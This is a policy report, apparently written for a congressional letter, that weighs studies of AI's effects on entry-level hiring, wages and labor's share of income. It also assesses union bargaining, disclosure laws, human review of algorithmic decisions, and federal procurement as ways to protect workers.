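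The three economists cannot rule out education as an alternative explanation. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. When the economists adjust for the share of workers with degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9, and the statistical evidence for it becomes weak. They point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is best at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach. That is a fair point, but it leaves no way to choose an estimate between 9 and 18 points.

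The decline also began too early for AI to explain all of it, as Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. In the payroll data, young people's exposed jobs gained about 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, but a return to normal is unlikely to explain the 17 that followed.

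The most important weakness may be that the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. It seems reasonable to believe the finding for office work in business but to doubt that the 19% figure holds for the whole country.

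### Other evidence on entry-level hiring

Government records point in the same direction as the payroll findings. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used employers' records to compare industries in each state. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the most AI-exposed fifth of industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Again, the main cause was a drop in hiring.

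The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover without the number of hires recovering if the workforce has shrunk. A firm that hires 88 people for a young workforce of 880 has the same rate as one that hires 100 for a workforce of 1,000. Tucker estimates that interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the employment decline. The study's main weakness is that it classifies industries instead of occupations, so a bank's security guards count as exposed along with its loan clerks. It also finds some signs that the trend changed around the start of the pandemic.

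Revelio Labs, which analyzes online job postings and professional profiles, finds a similar divide by seniority. In its *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025), a 10-point increase in a role's exposure to AI was associated with an 11% drop in demand for entry-level workers, after adjusting for industry and general trends. The company added that AI "certainly does not explain the whole decline". In the July 2026 edition of its *AI Labor Market Tracker*, demand was still weaker in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, mostly for junior roles.

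The tracker also looks at companies that have adopted AI, which it identifies by their job ads for people to integrate it. Their headcount grew 27% more than other companies' did. The difference was 31% for senior staff but only 6% for junior staff. These companies were already growing faster before they adopted AI, so the figures don't show that AI created the jobs, but they are evidence against the claim that adopters are shrinking. However, job postings are a poor substitute for data on hires, because the number of postings per hire has been rising for six years.

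Revelio Labs suggests that many employers cut hiring in anticipation of AI, before deploying any. If so, AI could be contributing to the decline in hiring even if adoption is slow. Some of the decline could also reverse if the tools work less well than employers expect.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied new graduates because they thought any effect of AI on employment should be easiest to see in that group. Unemployment among new graduates rises every summer, and they expected the class of 2026 to be the first to enter a job market with widespread AI use. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, using data through August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment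 rate.

Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike that summer, and it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result. The comparison has two limits. The survey includes few people in this narrow age range, so it could miss a moderate change. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the previous four years, and if the payroll study is right, employers were already hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs in those years.

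The labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute reaches a similar conclusion in its other *Class of 2026* (2026) paper. It says graduates work in occupations more exposed to AI, but this "does not appear to be driving labor market weakness". The institute attributes the weakness to low hiring across the economy. Low hiring would hurt young people most whatever its cause, because they are more likely to need a new job. The age pattern in the payroll data is therefore not proof of AI's influence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed workers start work at more similar ages.

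Some results are positive. Johnston and Makridis's *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found average gains in employment and total wages in more exposed sectors, but declines where AI substitutes for workers more directly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a ZipRecruiter survey in which 77% of recent graduates found a job within three months, up from 63% the year before. A ZipRecruiter economist cautioned that the job could be in fast food or driving for DoorDash.

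That caution may explain much of the conflict between the studies. Unemployment can hold steady even when there are fewer good first jobs. A graduate who wanted to be an insurance analyst and now delivers meals has a job, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate that Fairlie and Wu measured. In the payroll data she would appear, if at all, as growth in a less exposed occupation.

The most direct evidence on layoffs comes from California. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched the state's unemployment claims to claimants' former occupations. They found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI through May 2026. But claims from college-educated workers in those occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, as did claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In September the three-month average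 of exposed claims statewide fell by 4% or 9%, depending on the measure of exposure.

The Bay Area is also where technology companies had overhired most, so the increase there is weak evidence that AI in particular is the cause. Claims data are also a poor check on the payroll study's main finding, because new graduates with no work history usually can't claim benefits and so don't appear in the data.

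### Pay, productivity and labor's share of income

Pay has changed little for people who get jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between exposure and young workers' starting salaries, and only slightly slower raises for people who stayed with the same employer in exposed jobs. Their data cover base salaries but not bonuses, commissions or shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. Tucker, whose data cover earnings, found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

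The losses are larger for graduates as a group. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rates college majors by the occupations their graduates usually entered before the new AI tools spread, so a computer science graduate counts as exposed even if she works in a shop. The version the Census Bureau published in September estimates that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for the most exposed graduates. Part of the earnings loss came from moves into lower-paying sectors. These findings fit the payroll study well, because an employer can keep its starting salary unchanged and offer it to fewer people. The weakness is that the most exposed majors probably include several that the technology slump would have hurt even without AI.

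Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo, give a more alarming estimate in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations by how much people use Claude for their tasks and found no effect on employment, but a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023 in the occupations with the most use. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. They therefore seem to mean that wages were 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been, a much bigger claim than slightly slower growth.

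The estimate deserves caution because the losses are largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with none among top earners. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and those raises then slowed. In a comparison of the years before and after 2023, that slowdown could easily look like an effect of AI.

Workers' share of gross domestic income, the total income the economy produces, has been declining since about 2000, long before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed import competition, the market power of large companies and weaker unions. That share can fall even when pay rises. If total income grows from $100 to $106 while pay grows from $60 to $63, workers earn 5% more, but their share drops from 60% to about 59%.

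AI could now be adding to the decline in the share of gross domestic income that goes to pay. If it were doing so by replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. AI may also lower the share even if no one loses a job, because gross domestic income includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, and data centers full of chips that last only a few years make that allowance larger.

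### Forecasts and present effects

Forecasts are far more pessimistic than the data. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Ten percent of today's labor force is about 17 million people. Kelly's figure of up to 12 million job transitions by 2030 is a milder forecast.

Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu, who quote him, found no such spike. They also note that Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has. In the autumn, Berger (2026) saw growing evidence in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the year's labor market recovery had regained momentum.

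These results are a weak guide to 2028. The payroll data end in June 2026, and many of the hiring decisions in them date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. On one standard test of software engineering, the best score rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were blaming it for cutting. If he is right, AI caused fewer of the job losses before then than companies claimed, and the studies provide almost no evidence about what capable systems will do.

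There are reasons to doubt a rapid collapse in employment, too. Earlier technologies also created new occupations, and companies need time to reorganize around a new tool. But the evidence on either side doesn't provide a numerical estimate of job losses, and a government that waits for a clear rise in unemployment will have little time to build a program for people who lose their jobs.

### What the findings imply for the letter's requests

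The best-supported finding is the drop in entry-level hiring, which the letter's proposals would do least to address. If an insurer stops recruiting trainee adjusters, the people it would have hired get no notice, no retraining from the company and no union to bargain for them, because they are not its employees. A right to challenge a hiring decision won't help them if there is no vacancy. Most of them also have no work history, so they wouldn't get the higher unemployment benefits that Kelly later proposed. Public training could reach them, particularly apprenticeships that combine learning with a paid first job. Both the AFL-CIO and the administration want more of those apprenticeships.

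The California claims are better evidence for what Kelly and Fitzpatrick asked for. A 45-year-old programmer who loses her job could use early warning, retraining, and income support while she looks for work. Retraining only helps if there are other jobs she can move into, and the growth of less exposed occupations suggests there are, though perhaps at lower pay. So far the numbers justify help for particular groups and regions, but not a national income program on the scale Amodei's forecast would require. Congress could still design one in advance.

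Layoff notice and retraining don't address slower wage growth, because the affected workers still have their jobs. If employers are keeping most of the gains from AI, bargaining over pay is a more direct response, and the letter puts bargaining at the center. The fall in labor's share of income is too general, and has too many possible causes, to support any specific request in the letter.

The most encouraging finding for Kelly and Fitzpatrick is that young people's employment held up where AI assists them. They had argued that AI's effect depends on how people develop and use it. The payroll study doesn't prove this, since some jobs may be easier to automate than others regardless of what unions or employers prefer. Researchers could test the claim by comparing employers that use the same software differently, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do so because ADP's records don't identify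 the firms. A rule requiring employers to report when AI eliminates jobs or job functions would supply some of the missing data. It would need to cover canceled hiring as well as layoffs, but the letter's published passages ask only that employers inform their current workers.

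## Evidence on whether notice, human review and bargaining protect workers

The letter's proposals would do little for young people whom employers never hire, so their value depends on how well they protect people who already have jobs. Union contracts have the best record so far, and one led a news company to shut down two AI products. Disclosure laws have worked poorly, and people assigned to check software often follow it even when it is biased.

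### When an employer must bargain over technology

Under the National Labor Relations Act, a private employer whose workers have a union must bargain in good faith over the "terms and conditions of employment". Employers almost always have to bargain over the effects of a decision to automate, so the union can negotiate severance, transfers and retraining even if it can't bargain over the software itself. Whether employers also have to bargain over the decision depends largely on their reasons for it. If they do, the union can argue before the purchase that the company should buy different software or none.

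The Supreme Court distinguished between business decisions that require bargaining and those that don't in two cases that did not involve computers. In 1964, it ruled that Fibreboard Paper Products should have bargained before replacing its unionized maintenance workers with a contractor's staff to save money, since the company's basic operation had not changed. In 1981, it ruled that First National Maintenance could close part of its business without bargaining over that choice, even though union members lost their jobs. The Court saw the closure as a judgment about whether the business was worth running.

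An insurer that buys software to process the same claims, mainly to spend less on adjusters' wages, looks a lot like Fibreboard. If it stops selling home insurance and launches a new kind of automated product, it looks more like First National. Most real decisions will be a mixture, because the software is cheaper and also settles claims in minutes. At the start of 2026 the National Labor Relations Board had not yet ruled on layoffs caused by AI. In May 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had filed a charge accusing a production company of replacing performers with AI without bargaining. Other unions withdrew similar cases because they feared that Trump's appointees to the board would set a precedent against them.

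Bargaining over effects can come so late that a union can win money for its members but is unlikely to save their jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Relations/Refusal to Bargain (N.L.R.B.)* (2026) describes a case, not involving AI, in which the National Labor Relations Board held that Forepeak Steel had the right to lay off its workers and shut down but should have bargained over the economic consequences for them.

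Even when the duty to bargain covers a decision, the union cannot veto it. The employer must meet with the union, supply relevant information and consider its proposals, but may go ahead if the two sides reach a genuine deadlock. The union therefore gains time, information and any concessions it can win by threatening to strike. A lawyer who represents management said on a Jackson Lewis program that the right to bargain over such changes was "a great selling point for unions".

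A union can also give up this right in its contract. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lets the employer make certain changes alone. In December 2024 the board ruled that such a clause lets an employer act without bargaining only if the union has clearly and unmistakably given up its right to bargain on the subject. The case concerned cameras that a company had installed on its trash trucks (OnLabor, 2024). During Trump's first term the board had accepted much broader wording, and the law firm Perkins Coie (2026) reported that observers widely expected several other Biden-era decisions to be overturned. A union would be unwise to assume the 2024 rule will last. Employers are asking for explicit contract language on management's right to use technology, according to Bloomberg Government.

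### What unions have won in contracts

Some unions have written a duty to bargain over technology into their contracts rather than wait for the board. The Culinary Union, which represents casino workers in Las Vegas, won advance notice of new technology and a promise that employers will bargain in good faith over any decision to introduce AI. Its members also get more severance pay and benefits if they lose their jobs to technology. The contract makes automation slower and more expensive but doesn't forbid it.

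SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement requires studios to get an actor's consent, and pay for it, before they use AI to replicate the actor's image. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said in March 2026 that every agreement the union negotiates now includes AI protections, including notice and bargaining over synthetic performers. Even with payment, an unknown actor who badly needs the part may not feel free to refuse, much like the picker asked to agree to a scanner.

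Also in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won rules that mainly protect credit and pay. Studios can't require writers to use AI, must tell them if material they are given was generated by AI, and can't treat AI output as writing in order to reduce a writer's credit. Journalists in the NewsGuild have focused on notice and human oversight. Both unions have also sought a say over the use of members' work to train AI models. According to Bloomberg Government, the terms the two have won include advance notice of deals to license work for that purpose.

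The International Longshoremen's Association has the strictest clause, which prohibits fully automated technology. Dockworkers can close a port, and few other workers have that much leverage. Observers told Bloomberg Government that unions representing a large share of an industry's workers, such as those in casinos, will find it easier to win guardrails. A contract's AI terms therefore depend at least as much on the union's power as on the danger the technology poses to its members.

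### The Politico arbitration

A dispute at Politico tested such promises. The PEN Guild, the NewsGuild unit for journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

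NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) describes two breaches alleged by the union. During the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice presidential debate, Politico published AI-written live summaries that no editor had checked. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars. The company also removed errors without publishing the usual corrections. In March 2025, Politico launched a tool that wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. Some reports described *Roe v. Wade* as still the law or invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

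An arbitrator heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for the union on November 26. He found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain, and that it had published both products without human oversight. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. The company agreed to close the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

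These details come mostly from the union, but management did not dispute the outcome. Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, but added that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

The union won everything it could reasonably have hoped for, but enforcing a 60-day notice period took about 15 months from its first grievance in August 2024. Politico launched the second tool while the dispute over the first was still open, and subscribers could use it into 2026. The union's announcements don't mention compensation or any jobs saved by the ruling. They do show that a contract can force a company to withdraw a product, which no notice law discussed here has done.

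The clause also addresses employers' worry about having to negotiate over every software update, because it covers only tools that materially affect jobs. An improved spell-checker wouldn't trigger it. The arbitrator's criticism of the errors may matter less as AI improves, but Politico would still have to give notice and bargain over an error-free tool that materially affected jobs.

### What disclosure laws have revealed

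Workers without a union depend on laws, and New York City has the longest experience with one on AI in hiring. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary, and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched for these documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

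These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. A missing notice might mean that the company has no such tool, considers itself exempt, sent the notice by email, or is violating the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters say they weigh the score and work experience equally can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. Even applicants who receive the notice get limited use from it, because it must tell them how to request another process but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

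The state comptroller later audited the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency waited for complaints, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The Illinois notice law, which Cunningham and Witt (2026) discuss, took effect in January 2026 and is too new to have produced much evidence.

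Since March 2025, New York State has required employers that file a mass layoff notice to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, to name the technology. The National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none said that technology had contributed. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that the companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI.

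Employers across the country were much more willing to blame AI in their public layoff announcements. The form can't show which account is right, because employers fill it in themselves and decide what counts as a contribution.

A better notice law would define the covered tools by what they do instead of by how much weight a manager claims to give them. It would also collect notices in a public register, which New York City doesn't have, and pay inspectors to check them.

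### Why people defer to software

Human review is the most popular protection in the AFL-CIO's polling, but the research on it is discouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés in a total of 1,526 trials. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers used names and club memberships to signal race, and kept the candidates' qualifications about equal. Some participants received recommendations from simulated AI that favored one racial group.

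Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they saw unbiased recommendations or none at all. When the software's recommendations favored a group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched common stereotypes or reversed them, so existing prejudice alone doesn't explain their choices. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Participants who thought poorly of the recommendations were still influenced by them under some conditions. Those who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype.

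*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers who ran this experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. The argument has merit, but the experiment's design probably made deference more likely than it would be in some real cases. The candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. A manager might resist more if the software recommended dismissing her best picker.

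People have several reasons to defer to software. A score gives them a starting point, and they tend to adjust too little from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which participants judged criminal defendants before trial. In some conditions, seeing a risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Disagreeing with software also takes effort, which seems wasted if the software is usually right. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an earlier study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. If this holds generally, human review could become less useful as AI improves.

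Kaya and Bogers's own results are more encouraging. They studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter could examine a list of AI-recommended candidates or skip it and search the database directly. Recruiters working without the AI produced lists fairer to both sexes than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who examined the recommendations and then searched for more candidates. Lists also tended to be fairer when recruiters deliberated more.

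The Danish recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The database hid candidates' names, photographs and sex, which must have helped. One of the researchers also works for Jobindex. Still, the recruiters were professionals doing their real jobs, whereas most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The Jobindex recruiters viewed an average of about 106 résumés per vacancy and could add anyone they found, while Wilson's participants saw five résumés and had four minutes.

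### What gives a review force

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the right intentions. A warehouse manager who sees only a name and a productivity score lacks relevant information, and if she has to review 40 cases an hour, she has no time to ask whether a worker was injured or a scanner was broken.

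Managers who are allowed to override software may still have reason not to. If the company ranks them by how many cases they close, each dismissal they stop to question lowers their ranking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the software not harm a reviewer's career, and that reviewers train on cases in which the software is known to be wrong. Some workers can't override the software at all, which means they aren't overseeing it. *Federal AI legislation* (Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas, 2024) cites a 2024 survey by National Nurses United in which between 30% and 40% of nurses whose employers used AI said they could not correct certain assessments or predictions it made. Nearly 70% of those whose employers used software to assess how sick patients were said its assessments had differed from their own. The union opposes much of this technology and surveyed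 nurses who may share its view, so the percentages are uncertain.

European Union law is more specific than anything in the letter. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems, including those used in employment decisions. Employers must assign this oversight to trained staff with sufficient authority. But the paper notes that a regulator can't easily verify whether someone is able to override a system, and predicts that, until late 2027, contracts will settle that question if anything does.

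How often reviewers overrule the software can be a misleading measure of how well they catch its mistakes. Suppose the program recommends 1,000 disciplinary warnings, of which 100 are mistaken, and two managers each cancel 100 of them. Both have the same override rate, even if one cancels all the mistaken warnings and the other cancels only valid ones.

| | Justified warnings canceled | Mistaken warnings canceled | Mistaken warnings left standing |
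|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who cancels at random | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Manager who investigates | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Both managers have a correction rate of 10%, but the random one leaves more than four times as many workers with an undeserved warning. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining such rates with close study of individual cases and records of the time spent on each. It also recommends that a different person hear any appeal. An employer could go further and slip a few recommendations it knows to be wrong into the manager's queue. A law requiring all this would cost more than the letter's call for human judgment to "remain central", but it could be enforced.

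### Injuries and stress

The evidence that algorithmic management harms workers is strongest for warehouses. Oakford and colleagues cite the National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, which analyzed government injury records and found that about one in 15 Amazon employees at sites with more than 1,000 workers suffers a recordable injury each year. In about 95% of cases, the injured person missed work or had to move to other duties.

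The advocacy group attributes the high rate to surveillance, automated discipline and changing quotas. Injury records alone can't prove this, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots and in the goods they handle. The best evidence on pace is an internal Amazon study. In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the Senate labor committee, which Bernie Sanders then chaired, reported that the study had linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon replied that a second team had reviewed the study and found it invalid. Federal inspectors had separately cited the pace of lifting as a hazard. Quotas probably cause some of the injuries, but nobody has shown how many.

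Most of the research on stress comes from call centers, where software can monitor an agent's tone, speed and choice of words. In a 2023 survey that Oakford and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of workers said automated monitoring made their jobs more stressful. A 2021 study, which predates ChatGPT, found that where unions were more active, employers used monitoring more for training and less for discipline. Workers there thought the performance measures were fairer and reported less emotional exhaustion. The study doesn't prove that unions caused the difference, because better employers may be more willing to deal with unions. But union contracts are a plausible explanation, since the Communications Workers of America has negotiated limits at AT&T and Verizon on how often managers may listen to calls and how they may use the recordings.

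### Whether worker voice slows adoption

Employers fear that consulting workers will delay useful technology. The research on this covers older technologies, mostly in other countries, and its findings are mixed. *Unions and Innovation* (Menezes-Filho and Van Reenen, 2003), a review of earlier studies, found that unions in North America were consistently associated with lower spending on research. European studies, mostly British, did not find this. There was no consensus on either continent about whether unions slow the spread of new technology.

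Germany is a closer comparison because many workplaces there have a works council, an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some subjects, joint decisions. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) used surveys from 2016 and 2017 and found that workplaces with a council had less digital technology overall. Where many employees did physically demanding work, however, councils were associated with more of it, which suggests that workers welcome machines that reduce physical strain.

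Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) were better able to separate cause from coincidence in *Labor in the Boardroom*, which studied a 1994 German reform. The reform freed newly founded stock corporations from having to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while older corporations kept the rule. The corporations with worker representatives built up more capital. The study concerned board seats and capital such as buildings and machines, rather than bargaining over a scheduling program or investment in AI, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that giving workers power drives investment away.

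The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues, using a case study of the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom, that bargaining pushes employers to use AI in ways that complement workers' skills. A case study of one large company with strong unions can show that this approach is possible, but not that it would work at an American warehouse chain.

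Employers are probably right that bargaining delays particular tools, but whether the delay is a loss depends on the tool. For example, subscribers who read in Politico's AI output that *Roe v. Wade* was still the law would have been better off if Politico had delayed the tool.

### Who has a union, and how more workers could bargain

Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and in the private sector the figure is closer to 6%, so most private employees have no contract of the kind that stopped Politico. Even in journalism, only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, though another 41% said they would join one if they could, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*. Winning a union election doesn't guarantee a contract, either. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022 and still had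 no contract in September 2024.

Weak penalties help explain such delays. The labor board can order back pay for a worker fired illegally, but it can't fine the employer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rights to unionize and collectively bargain* argues that this gap encourages retaliation and bad-faith bargaining. In February 2026 the board's two Republican members upheld a 1970 rule under which a company that unlawfully refuses to bargain while it challenges a union's election victory owes workers nothing for the lost time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026). A warehouse could install its quota software during the months or years that such a challenge lasts.

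The main proposal to change this is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would create fines and let arbitrators settle a first contract if the two sides can't agree. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute again urged Congress to pass it as a response to AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) had argued that stronger bargaining rights deal with workplace technology better than rules for each new tool, because a union can respond when the tool changes. Fitzpatrick voted for the PRO Act in 2021. Kelly did not co-sponsor it then, but said in 2024 that he would vote for it. The bill has passed the House twice but never the Senate.

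Employers object that arbitrators who don't have to run the business would set its costs. They also dislike a provision that would let unions collect fees from workers who decline to join, even in states that now forbid this. The board's majority raised a narrower objection to paying workers for lost bargaining. Littler's *NLRB Declines to Overrule Ex-Cell-O* summarizes the majority's view that any amount would be speculative because nobody knows what the two sides would have agreed on. That is true of wages in a contract that never existed, but much less true of a fixed fine or of 60 days' pay from a company that skipped a 60-day notice period.

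States can do little for most private employees because federal law governs their bargaining. They can do more for public employees, and the Center for American Progress' *State and Local Policymakers Can Raise Standards and Build Power for Workers* suggests making AI a subject on which public agencies must bargain. Massachusetts has also created a statewide bargaining system for rideshare drivers, whom app companies treat as independent contractors. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the state has certified a bargaining unit for its 31,882 active drivers, the largest new unit in more than 80 years. An app assigns these drivers' rides, a form of algorithmic management, so their first contract could be an important test. The firm warns that federal law may preempt the whole system.

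The labor board could also act without Congress. It could presume that an employer must bargain over the decision whenever AI directly causes layoffs, unless the employer shows that labor costs played no part. Unions would no longer have to prove a motive that only the company knows. But an employer could spread the dismissals over a year and deny that AI caused them, and the current board is unlikely to adopt such a rule. The rule would also help only workers who already have a union.

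## What the president could do through federal purchasing and agency guidance

Kelly and Fitzpatrick told Trump that his administration could act while Congress was still working on legislation. They were largely right about the government's own workplaces and the software it buys, but their claim is weaker if it also covers all employees of companies that sell to the government.

If a veterans' hospital buys a scheduling program, the president can tell the hospital how to use it on its nurses, and can require the vendor to supply one that shows nurses why they got a shift. He would find it harder to regulate how the vendor treats its own engineers and cleaners. A rule covering contractors' own workers would also affect far more people, since the Labor Department has long estimated that federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers.

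### How a condition reaches an AI seller

A president usually starts with an executive order, which instructs agencies but doesn't by itself change a contract. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then explains the order in a memorandum to agency heads. A law journal article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures officials can follow.

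The officials who sign contracts need exact wording, most of which they take from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for purchases, and from agencies' own supplements to it. Amending the rulebook normally requires public comment and can take years. An agency that needs to act sooner can issue a class deviation, which changes the wording for a whole category of contracts before the formal amendment is finished. If a seller violates a clause in a signed contract, the government can withhold payment or end the contract.

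The administration has taken nearly all these steps for a different purpose. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI". It requires the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy, such as those behind ChatGPT, to be truthful and ideologically neutral. He gave OMB 120 days to write guidance, and it took 141. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directed agencies to put the new terms in every LLM contract they offered from then on.

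The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, then wrote a standard clause. It circulated a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and put the final version into effect on October 19 as a class deviation. Agencies could impose the first conditions about five months after Trump's order, but the standard clause took almost fifteen months.

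Worker protections could follow the same route and would probably take about as long, because GSA (2026) allows class deviations to add language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires. An instruction on how agencies treat their own employees needs no contract, so it could take effect the day the president signed it. The government-wide purchasing rules change more slowly. In late October, they still didn't cover how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

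### The Biden administration's attempt

President Joe Biden tried both voluntary advice and binding instructions. In his October 2023 order on AI, he told the Labor Department to write principles for employers and developers. The department published eight in May 2024 and added more detailed advice that October. It asked employers to give workers "genuine input" into AI systems, tell them how the systems were used, keep humans in charge of important decisions, limit the use of workers' data, and retrain people whose jobs changed.

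The AFL-CIO later asked for much the same. Employers did not have to follow the department's principles, which lost the president's support after about eight months, when Trump revoked Biden's order.

Biden's instructions to agencies had more lasting effects. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2024, required agencies to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. It also listed outreach to federal employees' unions as one way to consult the people affected. OMB covered purchasing in a second memorandum, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024).

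Trump's OMB replaced both memoranda on April 3, 2025, but kept much of their structure, including testing, human oversight and a waiver process. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, describes the new rules for agencies' use of AI as similar but more flexible and more dependent on each agency. The replacements omit the duty to notify people of adverse decisions and the reference to unions.

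A president can easily reverse a predecessor's guidance, as Biden's experience shows. A clause in a signed contract lasts somewhat longer because it stays until someone modifies the contract, though a new administration can stop enforcing it.

### What agencies must already do

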